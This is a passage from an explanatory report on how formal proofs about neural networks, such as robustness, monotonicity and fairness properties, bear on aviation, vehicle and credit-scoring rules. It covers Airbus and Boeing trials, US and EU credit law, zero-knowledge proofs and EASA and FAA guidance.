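0.05 × |f(x)|, if |f(x)| > 10.

Specialists in aircraft structures helped set these limits. They allow small stresses more relative error, since a 5% limit on a stress near zero would be almost impossible to meet. But the allowed change drops abruptly above 10, so an estimate of 10 may change by 1 while an estimate of 11 may change by only 0.55.

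The team tested each network at 1,000 points chosen to represent the operating domain. They first used an adversarial attack to search for load changes that would push at least one stress estimate past its limit. Where the attack failed, they used bound propagation to try to prove stability. They then ran a complete MILP-based verifier on the points that were still unresolved. The table gives the results for two of the networks.

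| | Network trained for 2 passes through the data | Network trained for 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by bound propagation | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the MILP verifier | 4 | 23 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Total time, as a share of the time for the MILP verifier alone | 6% | 29% |

The combination was much faster than the complete verifier alone, partly because that verifier is slow at finding counterexamples that an attack finds quickly. Even so, the last 23 points took 96% of the total time for the second network, and about 14 times as long per point as the last four did for the first network. A firm therefore can't assume that the final version of a network will be as quick to verify as an early one.

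In both networks, the proofs showed that every point that survived the attack was stable. The attack had therefore found every unstable point among those tested, but an engineer could not have known this without the proofs. Ducoffe and colleagues warn that more stable networks may need stronger attacks.

### What a refuted point means

Both networks failed at about 44% of the points, but individual stress estimates may fail much less often, because a point fails if any one of the 81 estimates can break its limit. If each estimate had a 0.7% chance of doing so, independently of the others, about 43% of the points would fail.

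Some failures may also come from the physics. Suppose one load adds 100 to the stress on a part and an opposing load takes away 80, leaving 20. If the first load is 5% higher and the second 5% lower, the stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29, a change of 9 when the limit allows only 1. A network that copied the simulation perfectly would therefore fail at this point, because passing would require a wrong prediction.

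Airbus could tell whether a counterexample comes from a faulty requirement or a network error by running the original simulation on it. If the simulation gives the same large change, the requirement needs correcting. If it doesn't, the network has made an error that could lead an airline to leave a weakened part in service. The simulation is too slow for daily use, but it should be practical for a few hundred counterexamples.

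The results are also little evidence of accuracy. The network trained for only two epochs passed at 558 points, slightly more than the 552 for the one trained for 500 epochs. An assessor who looked only at stability would have no reason to prefer the network with more training.

### Boeing's collision-avoidance networks

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, a team from Imperial College London and Boeing, used a verifier called Venus to analyse two of Boeing's neural network systems. They looked for the conditions under which the systems operate safely, and for counterexamples where safety could not be guaranteed. They concluded that formal verification can be applied to such systems.

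Cofer also reports a later study in which Collins and Boeing used the Marabou verifier on a collision-avoidance network. When two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart, the network always turned its aircraft away from the other. But it did not turn away when another aircraft approached and was at a set minimum distance. Cofer classes this as unintended behaviour. The danger depends on whether a turn at that distance could still prevent a collision.

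Collins used runtime monitoring as well as verification for this kind of system. In a demonstration that Cofer describes, a runtime monitor predicted where the network's plan and a backup plan would each take the aircraft, then chose between them. One scenario tested whether the monitor would protect the aircraft from a deliberately defective network.

### An international standard for the method

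ISO/IEC's 2023 standard on neural network robustness describes a common procedure for this work and defines four properties. The table shows how they apply to the bearing estimator.

| Property | What it concerns | Question about the bearing estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when inputs change | Does the estimate hold when the readings are slightly wrong? |
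| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when inputs change | How many hours does the estimate change when vibration rises by 10%? |
| Relevance | How an input's effect ranks against the effects of other inputs | Does vibration affect the estimate more than temperature does? |
| Reachability | Whether an AI agent can reach a set of states in a given environment | Can a maintenance planner that follows the estimates leave a worn-out bearing in service? |

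The standard's note on sensitivity seems to contain a mistake. It describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when an input change is informative, which contradicts the definition above the note. Reachability is a closed-loop property, unlike the other three.

These terms do not always match those used in aviation. ISO/IEC's "stability" is close to local robustness. Cofer also uses "stability" for the response to small changes around training points, but reserves "robustness" for inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain. A proof that the bearing estimator tolerates small errors at ordinary temperatures would therefore be evidence of stability in Cofer's sense, but would not show how the estimator behaves at the highest operating temperature the manufacturer allows. An assessor who receives a certificate of "robustness" should check the input region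 in the property file before relying on that term.

ISO/IEC defines a domain as the set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment. In one of its examples, a system that captures faces might require a face at least 40 pixels wide and high, with more than 70% of it visible. An engineer can check these conditions on a photograph but can't easily turn them into the limits on each pixel that a verifier needs. Lenders have less trouble because attributes such as income and length of employment are usually already inputs to the network.

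ISO/IEC explains that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but that proving it requires formal analysis. It therefore presents formal methods as complementary to other methods. The Airbus trial needed both kinds of analysis, because proofs established that the first network is stable at each of the 558 points, but estimating how much of the whole operating domain is stable requires statistics. If the 1,000 points are a random sample, the share of stable points in the domain is probably between 53% and 59%.

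### Testing methods for approval

ForMuLA fed into Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a larger two-year research project for EASA. Its members were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that works on formal methods for AI. They studied speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of aircraft damage in photographs, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. The networks for the first two tasks differ greatly from those in the bearing and stress trials. Their inputs are recordings and images, and their targets are statistical, such as a 10% word error rate for speech and 95% accuracy for damage detection.

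The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) final report* (2024) distinguishes changes to an image at the level of pixels, domain, objects, scenes and scenarios. For the damage detector, a slight shift in brightness could be a pixel-level change, while a ladder in front of the dent would change the scene. A proof that lets each pixel vary by a small amount covers the brightness shift but not the ladder.

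The consortium also tested methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and represents the conditions of use. It found that all of them gave imprecise information and required careful analysis by experts, and that no single method or tool was enough. Gaps in the data also limit proofs around test points. If the test data contain no bearings from aircraft that fly in desert dust, a verifier can prove every property around every test point and still not cover those aircraft.

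The manufacturer's view of the maturity of formal methods agrees with EASA's finding about scale. In a 2023 presentation, Cofer judged that simple networks with a few numerical sensor inputs, each with known limits, could eventually serve even the most critical functions, but that complex networks, especially those that process images, could not yet meet the objectives. Verifiers have improved since then, but networks with thousands of varying inputs remain difficult to verify.

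### How much weight the trials can bear

These trials show that engineers can write useful requirements for industrial networks and determine whether the networks meet them. They are much weaker evidence that a typical aviation network would pass. There are only a few trials, and the firms chose which networks to submit and which results to publish. Collins listed "positioning Collins as a tech leader" among the goals of ForMuLA, and slides from the MLEAP project show that Numalis sells robustness software and edits ISO/IEC's standard on AI robustness. These interests don't make the results wrong, and both Airbus and Collins published failures. But an authority would learn more from a trial in which it chose the networks itself.

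The two maintenance trials also had lower stakes than flight control. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), from Thales and KTH, studied an application closer to onboard use. They used Marabou to verify the local robustness of networks meant to detect faults inside a satellite, where repairs are costly, but these networks also only report faults and do not steer the satellite.

None of these projects was an application to certify a product, so no certification decision depended on their proofs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report on a related project between EASA and the software company Daedalean, states that its contents create no expectation of future approval. It also stresses that a developer must ensure that guarantees still hold when a network moves from the development computer to the one on the aircraft.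 The Airbus trial used prototype networks and ran on a machine with an Apple M2 Pro processor, so Airbus would have to verify the final networks again, as deployed.

A bank and its supervisor could run a similar trial on a scoring network, which usually has far fewer inputs than the Airbus surrogates. They could check monotonicity, stability under clerical errors and the treatment of protected groups, and publish the shares proved, refuted and left unknown. If a verifier finds that a small change in the loads causes a large change in stress, Airbus engineers can run the simulation to find out which answer is right. A lender has no simulation for checking whether an applicant would have repaid when a small change in income turns an approval into a refusal.

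## What credit rules ask for and which parts a proof can answer

None of the main US or EU rules on credit scoring requires a mathematical proof, so a lender that has a proof must work out which duties it helps to meet. A verifier can check a duty only if somebody can write it as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. Some credit rules come close to that form, while others concern repayment, intentions or how a lender explains its decisions.

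### Model risk guidance in the United States

From 2011, US banks based their model validation on a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April. On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The revised guidance has no section on credit scoring, so banks have to apply its general principles to credit-scoring models.

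A proof is most useful for what the guidance calls conceptual soundness, where the bank assesses and documents the model's design, assumptions, data and developmental testing. The agencies accept that examining a model's theoretical construction may be impractical, and suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models instead. They don't mention proofs, but a proof of monotonicity would serve the same purpose. Nobody can work out a lending theory by inspecting a few thousand weights, but a verifier can establish that the network meets a particular expectation of the bank's credit officers for every applicant. A refutation is just as useful, because it identifies behavior that a validator would want explained, such as the toy network's score rising with debt over a quarter of the domain.

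A proof cannot contribute to outcomes analysis, because whether borrowers repaid is not a property of the network. For ongoing monitoring, the bank can measure the share of new applicants who fall outside the verified region. That share would not reveal that a recession had changed how likely applicants with the same data are to repay.

The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get things changed. A certificate that a small program can check is useful to these experts, but they still have to challenge the choice of property to prove.

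The agencies' definition of a model excludes deterministic rules with no statistical theory behind them. A cut-off of 0.9 is probably such a rule, although a claim about approvals depends on the cut-off as much as on the score. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it may cover only part of a system. If a bank uses a language model to read payslips and passes the income figure to an ordinary scoring network, the guidance covers only the scoring network. A proof about that network would hold even if the language model misread every payslip. According to the OCC, the agencies plan to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

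The guidance sets no enforceable standards, so the agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. A proof therefore cannot satisfy a requirement under the guidance. At most, it can persuade an examiner that the bank understands its model.

### Discrimination law and the age rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, sex, marital status and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. The official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age as a variable, but no other prohibited ground.

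A lender can show that it meets this rule by listing the network's inputs. The rule also limits what US lenders can learn from the German Credit experiments that flipped the recorded gender. Those networks took gender as an input, so a US lender could not use them even if they scored well.

The age rule is closer to something a verifier can check. A scoring system may not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant, which under Regulation B means someone aged 62 or over. One part of the regulation's definition compares elderly applicants with the younger age group that the system favours most. Write s(a, z) for the score of an applicant of age a whose other inputs are z. A strict version of the condition is

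for all z, all a ≥ 62 and all a' from 18 to 61: s(a, z) ≥ s(a', z).

Like monotonicity, this is a global property of two copies of the network. The verifier also needs constraints that exclude impossible pairs, such as a 62-year-old and a 25-year-old who have both worked for 40 years. If the lender sorts applicants by age and uses a separate network for each group, the verifier has to compare two different networks. If elderly applicants fall in a narrower age range, the CFPB treats such a system as scoring age and requires that it not disadvantage them as a class.

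A proof of the strict condition would be good evidence on this part of the rule. A single counterexample would not prove a breach, because the duty concerns elderly applicants as a class and the counterexample may describe a person who does not exist. The definition also covers treatment less favourable than the lender's experience warrants, and only repayment data can show whether that has occurred.

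According to the CFPB, a lender that uses age in this way must also revalidate the system often enough to keep it statistically sound, for example by checking the delinquency rate in each band of scores. A robustness proof cannot replace this revalidation, which the lender must do on its own data once that data is available.

### Disparate impact after July 2026

The toy lender that approved all the men and half the women used no protected characteristic, but its employment input was a proxy for sex. For almost fifty years, Regulation B indicated that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply. This allowed disparate-impact claims, in which people could challenge a neutral policy that harmed a protected group more than others without adequate justification.

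In April 2026, the CFPB amended the regulation to state that the effects test does not apply under the Act. The commentary now treats a neutral criterion as unlawful only if it serves as a proxy that somebody designed or applied to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

The legal dispute is about how to read the statute. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic, and the bureau argues that the Act lacks the wording about effects that led the Supreme Court to allow claims based on effects in employment and housing law. Opponents rely partly on a 1976 Senate report, written in the expectation that courts and agencies would be free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. On policy, the bureau worries that liability for effects pushes lenders to consider protected characteristics, while many commenters on the proposal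 argued that the effects test matters more as lenders adopt complex AI.

The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and two lawsuits challenge it. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary Judgment* reports that the plaintiffs in the Washington case, filed in May, did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. In November the bureau asked that court to uphold the rule (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*). The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the other case on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

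A lender still has reasons to measure the effects. A court may restore the test, and the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. If a court strikes down the rule, lenders may be protected for what they did under it. The National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* explains that ECOA shields anyone who acted in good-faith conformity with an official rule later struck down, though it is uncertain what "good faith" and "conformity" require.

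A verifier contributes little whichever side wins. Under the old test, the lender needed approval rates for each group and a business justification. The new test depends on what somebody intended, which a proof about the model's weights can't establish, because two lenders could deploy identical weights with different intentions.

### Reasons for refusal

A US lender that refuses an application must be able to give the applicant specific reasons. Under the CFPB's commentary, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

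The bureau had applied this duty to machine learning in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. In the second, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the bureau's checklist of sample reasons when those reasons did not fit. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty remains, because the circulars only interpreted it and the 2026 rule did not change that part of Regulation B.

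Exact Shapley values show how much each input contributed to a score, but only relative to some background group. Regulation B's commentary accepts two comparisons for scoring systems but requires neither. The lender can compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants.

With a network, even the narrower comparison can give different reasons depending on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The toy lender refuses an applicant at (0.6, 0.4), who scores 0.8. Someone at (0.5, 0.4) differs only in debt, and someone at (0.6, 0.5) differs only in length of employment. Both score exactly 0.9 and pass. A lender that compares the applicant with just one of them finds only one reason. If it uses both, each factor accounts for −0.05 and the notice should list both.

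Monotonicity makes such a notice more sensible. An applicant who reads "missed payments" will assume that fewer missed payments would have helped, or at least done no harm. If the network is not monotone, that assumption could be false.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, unless it is used to detect fraud. The duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending act postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

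Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. A local robustness proof directly addresses this resilience requirement if the region of inputs it covers reflects errors that occur in practice, such as mistyped incomes.

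However, the Act does not specify how large an input error decisions must survive, or for what share of applicants. For errors of 0.05 in each input, the toy lender can guarantee the decisions for about 82% of its domain, but Article 15 does not determine whether that is appropriate. The phrase "as resilient as possible" also cannot be read alone, because a classifier that approves everybody would be the most resilient. The accuracy requirement in the same article rules out that classifier, but accuracy has to be established from data.

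Article 15 also requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make the model fail. For a lender, these might be applications with adjusted figures, and a proof could cover every adjustment an applicant can plausibly make. It would not cover data poisoning, which the article also names, because a network trained on tampered data can still be proved robust to those adjustments.

A harmonised European standard could fill in some of the missing detail. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, the law presumes that a firm following it meets the duties it covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on accuracy and robustness, but they missed the original 2025 deadline. Their draft on these two subjects is prEN 18229-2. Following ISO/IEC's existing standard on formal methods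 for neural networks does not by itself create this presumption.

A lender that develops its own scoring network generally checks its compliance without an outside assessor. A proof would go into the technical documentation, where a financial supervisor might examine it later. An error in choosing the region the proof covers could therefore go unnoticed for years.

### Two rulings on credit scores

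The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect someone. Credit bureaus used to argue that they only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person.

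A bureau may not know each lender's cut-off, in which case it cannot prove that approvals stay the same. It could instead prove a limit on how far errors move the score, like the one for the toy network, and any lender could combine that limit with its own cut-off.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

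A verifier can produce that kind of statement and guarantee it. For the applicant at (0.6, 0.4), it can prove that the toy lender approves every debt ratio up to 0.5 and refuses every higher one, as long as employment stays at 0.4. Testing a few values would support the same statement, but in an irregular network it might miss an isolated range where the decision flips back. The applicant would still need the numbers explained in ordinary language.

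| Duty | What a proof can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness (US guidance) | The score follows a stated expectation for every applicant in the region | Whether the expectation is right |
| Outcomes analysis (US guidance) | Nothing | Whether borrowers repay as predicted |
| Monitoring (US guidance) | Limits for a runtime monitor | Changes in what the same inputs mean |
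| No prohibited variable except age (Regulation B) | Little, because a list of inputs is enough | Proxies |
| No negative value for elderly applicants' age (Regulation B) | Elderly applicants never score lower than otherwise identical younger ones | Whether the lender's experience warrants the treatment |
| Accurate reasons for refusal (Regulation B) | Exact contributions of each input | The choice of comparison group |
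| Robustness (AI Act, Article 15) | Stated errors do not change the decision | Which errors are realistic, and applicants near the cut-off |
| Accuracy (AI Act, Article 15) | Nothing | Performance on real applicants |
| Explanation of an automated decision (GDPR) | Which changes in the data would have reversed the result | Whether the applicant can understand the explanation |

### Should supervisors give a proof extra weight?

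The argument for giving a proof extra weight is that it covers every input in its region. Suppose a network breaks a rule for one applicant in a million. A test of 100,000 random applicants has only about a 10% chance of finding the fault, but a complete verifier will find it if the run finishes. A proof also requires the lender to state the property exactly, and an examiner can dispute an exact statement more easily than a general assurance that the model is "robust".

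A fault that affects one applicant in a million is trivial under a duty of accuracy, but it is more serious if the rule allows no exceptions or if applicants who discover the fault can exploit it.

The objection is that calling a property "proved" can make it seem well chosen when it isn't. The lender chooses the property, the region and often the verifier. A lender could try errors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 around the toy applicant at (0.4, 0.6), find that the property fails at 0.2, and report only the proof at 0.1. The proof would be valid, but the supervisor would not know that the lender had picked the region after seeing the results. Giving proofs extra weight might also encourage lenders to neglect outcomes analysis and to choose networks that are easy to verify over ones that predict repayment better.

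Both arguments are sound, and they support giving a proof weight only under two conditions. The bank's independent validators should use evidence about real errors to set the property and the region before anyone runs the verifier, and the bank should report every refuted and unknown result. A proof could then replace sampling tests of the same property, but it should not reduce the amount of outcomes analysis.

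### Showing a proof without revealing the model

A lender may not want to publish its network's weights, because competitors could copy the network and applicants could game it. A supervisor can usually inspect the model in confidence, but applicants and consumer groups cannot. A bank that buys a scoring model may also be unable to inspect it fully, because the vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology. The Federal Reserve guidance acknowledges this but still recommends that the bank validate the product.

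A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A linear scorecard shows one of the building blocks. Suppose the lender's secret weights are w₁ = −3 points per missed payment and w₂ = 2 points per year of employment. The lender publishes a commitment to each weight,

C₁ = g^w₁ · h^r₁ and C₂ = g^w₂ · h^r₂,

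where g and h are public elements of a suitable mathematical group and r₁ and r₂ are secret random numbers. The commitments hide the weights, and the lender cannot change the weights afterwards without the change showing.

An applicant with 4 missed payments and 10 years of employment should score 4 × (−3) + 10 × 2 = 8. Anyone can calculate C₁⁴ · C₂¹⁰, which is a commitment to this score. The lender then reveals the score and the combined random number 4r₁ + 10r₂, and the applicant checks that g⁸ · h^(4r₁ + 10r₂) equals this product. The applicant then knows that the lender used the committed weights, but has only one equation for two unknown weights.

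Proofs for neural networks are more complicated, because the lender must also prove that each hidden ReLU was on or off without revealing its value. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that does this for fully connected ReLU networks. The lender commits to its weights once. Each applicant then receives the decision, a certificate of individual fairness and a zero-knowledge proof that both come from the committed network. The certificate gives a distance from the applicant within which anyone would get the same decision, whatever their protected characteristics. The experiments used small networks and included the German Credit dataset.

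If every customer's proof refers to the same commitment, the lender cannot show an auditor a fair network and use another for customers. The method cannot show that the inputs are true or that the distance is large enough to matter. Like any certificate for one applicant, it also does not address proxies.

The results can reveal more about the model than the cryptography does. In the scorecard example, a second applicant with a different mix of inputs has a second equation, so the two applicants can together solve for both weights. A fairness certificate reveals less, but the distance it reports still indicates how close an applicant is to the decision boundary, so a group of applicants could begin to map that boundary by pooling their certificates.

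A zero-knowledge proof also does not settle a trade-secret dispute in the EU. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court held that a firm that claims an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' rights. A proof that the network is fair would not tell the customer why the company refused her.

### A worked claim: "the score never rises with missed payments"

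No rule described here explicitly requires this property. A lender might still claim it to support the model's conceptual soundness and to show that "missed payments" is a sensible reason to give in a refusal notice.

Let m be the number of missed payments in the past 24 months, from 0 to 24, and let z stand for all the other inputs. The verifier has to show that

for every permitted z and every m from 0 to 23: s(m + 1, z) ≤ s(m, z).

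Proving that another missed payment never raises the score takes 24 checks, one for each one-payment increase. Together they also cover larger increases, because a series of steps that never raise the score cannot raise it overall. The lender could also design the network to have this property, or train an ordinary network until it passes the checks, as in the work on monotonic networks.

| Part of the claim | What the lender would record |
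|---|---|
| Region | 0 to 24 missed payments and every permitted combination of the other inputs; applicants with no payment history are excluded |
| Assumptions | The deployed network has the verified weights and rounding; the input code counts missed payments correctly; the other inputs stay the same |
| Evidence | A "proved" verdict for all 24 steps; a certificate checked by an independent program; a comparison of the input code's counts with a sample of original credit files |
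| Remaining gaps | Missing records, changes in other inputs, later versions of the network, and whether the score predicts repayment |

If the software stores a missing record ("no history") as 0, the verified region includes the applicants the lender meant to exclude, whereas a code such as 99 keeps them out. The Equifax fault shows that the assumption about the input code can also fail.

The assumption that other inputs stay the same is the weakest. Consider the score

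s = 1 − 0.1 × ReLU(m − 1) − 0.5d,

where d is the debt ratio. The score never rises with m, so the lender can prove the property. A borrower with three missed payments and a debt ratio of 0.6 scores 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. Suppose the borrower misses a fourth payment, another lender writes off the loan, and the recorded debt ratio falls to 0.3. The score becomes 1 − 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.55. It has risen after a missed payment, and the theorem is still true.

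The lender can fix this case by counting written-off loans as debt, which keeps the debt ratio at 0.6 and lowers the score to 0.4. To support the broader claim about what happens after a missed payment, it would need to list every input that a missed payment can change and verify their combined effect, much as a closed-loop proof includes the motion of the machine. Otherwise it should narrow the claim to "an additional missed payment never raises the score if nothing else on the file changes". In either case, the lender would still need repayment records to show that the score ranks borrowers correctly.

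## What aviation, road and plant rules ask for and which parts a proof can answer

None of the main safety rules for aircraft, vehicles and plants requires a mathematical proof about a neural network, even though the rules centre on events that might seem suited to proof, such as two aircraft colliding or a tank overflowing. A manufacturer can usually state more exactly than a lender what its product must never do. EASA currently keeps neural networks out of the most critical aircraft functions even when the developer has a proof.

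### From the AI Act to aviation rules

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to credit scoring, but for civil aviation and motor vehicles the Act relies on each sector's own law to adopt requirements for AI, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. EASA drafts those requirements for aviation, and on 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. EASA wrote them in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15, so aircraft makers should eventually face the same robustness duty as lenders.

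The proposal is not yet law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The text sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will adapt these standards to individual areas of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) says the second proposal was planned for 2026, but it had not appeared by September. Until it does, a maker of flight controls cannot know exactly what evidence its product will need.

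Rules for systems that act with little or no human involvement will take longer. EASA addressed these systems in June 2026 in a draft of its next concept paper, a guidance document that comes before formal rules. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, the method used to train the verified racing car's controllers.

### What EASA asks a developer to show

EASA's concept paper of March 2024, on which the proposal builds, gives the details of its approach. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the concept paper's objectives from the point of view of two helicopter makers and an avionics firm. A proof helps meet some of these objectives much more than others.

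| What EASA asks for | What a proof can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model meets its requirements | Stated limits on the output hold throughout a region | Whether the requirements are right |
| The model is stable and robust across its operational design domain | The parts of the domain that a verifier can cover | Conditions that nobody can express as limits on the inputs |
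| Measurable limits on how well the model generalises to new data | Little by itself | How often new inputs fall outside the verified region |
| The version on the aircraft performs as well as the trained one | A limit on the difference between the two | The sensors and the code around the network |
| The data represent the intended conditions | Nothing | Conditions missing from the data |
| People can understand the outputs they rely on | Little | Whether an explanation helps a pilot in time |

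A limit on generalisation is statistical. If a network that recognises runways is wrong on 1% of 10,000 independent test images, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on new images from the same source is below about 1.2%. A robustness proof around every test image would not give this figure, because it does not show how often new images resemble the test images. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to meet this objective with extensive testing, supported by theoretical analysis that may include robustness guarantees.

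Proofs are most useful for the robustness objective. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA wants evidence that covers the entire operational design domain, including edge cases and corner cases, and no finite set of tests can provide it. A verifier can cover the whole range of a condition if engineers can express it as limits on the network's inputs, which is possible for an altitude between 0 and 10,000 ft but not for "light rain".

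The deployment objective also suits a verifier, which can prove a limit on how far the outputs of the trained and deployed networks differ when both receive the same input. For the toy credit network and its quantised version, that limit cannot be below 0.08, because their scores differ by that much for the applicant at (0.64, 0.46). EASA also expects a developer to analyse the effects of any later change to the hardware or software that runs the network, because the earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

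Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal methods, runtime monitors and automated test generation as acceptable means of compliance. The agency's ForMuLA project had already found some formal methods suitable. But EASA is still developing its guidance framework with other stakeholders, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). For now, the agency handles early applications through special conditions and other project-specific documents, so a developer that wants credit for a proof has to agree this with EASA case by case.

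The verifier itself may also need approval. EASA suggests that a firm may not have to qualify an AI-based tool if the tool's outputs are fully and independently verified, but should qualify it if the firm relies on those outputs without such a check. A similar principle already applies to conventional avionics software. A verifier would therefore be more practical if it produced a certificate that a small independent program could check, because the developer could qualify that program instead of the verifier.

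### Which functions a network may perform

Aviation rules assign each item of software or hardware a level based on the worst effect an error in it could have, from A (catastrophic) through D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). EASA will initially accept only machine-learning components that include no level A or B items and are trained offline by supervised learning, which means from examples with known answers. The early ACAS Xu networks would meet the training condition because they learned from a table of correct advice, but the racing car's controllers would not.

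No proof exempts a network from these limits. The agency set them because operating experience and accepted assurance techniques are lacking, so better proofs could help relax them later. A developer also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable when nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A proof can guarantee that such a system never commands a descent below a certain height, but it does not help a pilot understand why the system commands a descent.

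### The US approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications instead of general guidance. It settles each new question in an "issue paper", a document in which the agency and an applicant agree how to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an example in which Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

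Collins described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA approved the agreed method in an issue paper. There is no mention of a formal proof in the account, so tests and documentation seem to have been enough for an advisory function at level D.

For other networks, the FAA expects applicants to write requirements based on six characteristics of the trained model. A verifier can directly establish limits on one of them, sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Precision, expected error, level of confidence and data completeness all depend on data. Data completeness requires modelling data that cover the valid input values.

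The remaining characteristic is behaviour. The FAA calls an output intended when the input is inside the operational design domain and unintended when the input is outside it. Robustness proofs usually cover only inputs inside the domain, so they give no evidence about unintended behaviour. The developer could also run the verifier on inputs outside the domain, for example to prove that a network never recommends an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, even when the reported weight is impossible. Another option is a runtime monitor that rejects inputs outside the domain.

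The FAA's approach may suit proofs better than Europe's in one respect. The agency worries that the industry's draft standard puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deploy. A proof about the final weights is evidence about the deployed model and holds regardless of how the developer trained it.

### A joint standard still in draft

That draft standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, comes from a joint committee of SAE International, a US-based standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Once both authorities recognise it, a manufacturer could follow one process in the US and Europe, as it does for conventional software.

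The first edition of the standard will cover only supervised models that do not change in use, and only up to level C, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish an analysis of reinforcement learning in June 2027.

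The committee's presentation of the draft to the FAA does not mention formal methods, but it describes several safeguards that a proof cannot replace, including a hazard assessment of the whole system and requirements for data quality. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that after integrating the implemented model with the surrounding software, the developer must check that the model still performs like the trained one, because tests of individual software items cannot show this.

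### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It grades them from A to D according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. For the two highest grades, the 2018 edition recommends formal verification of software units, though less strongly than inspection. That recommendation suits conventional code, but proving that a neural network's software multiplies and adds correctly would give no assurance about its weights.

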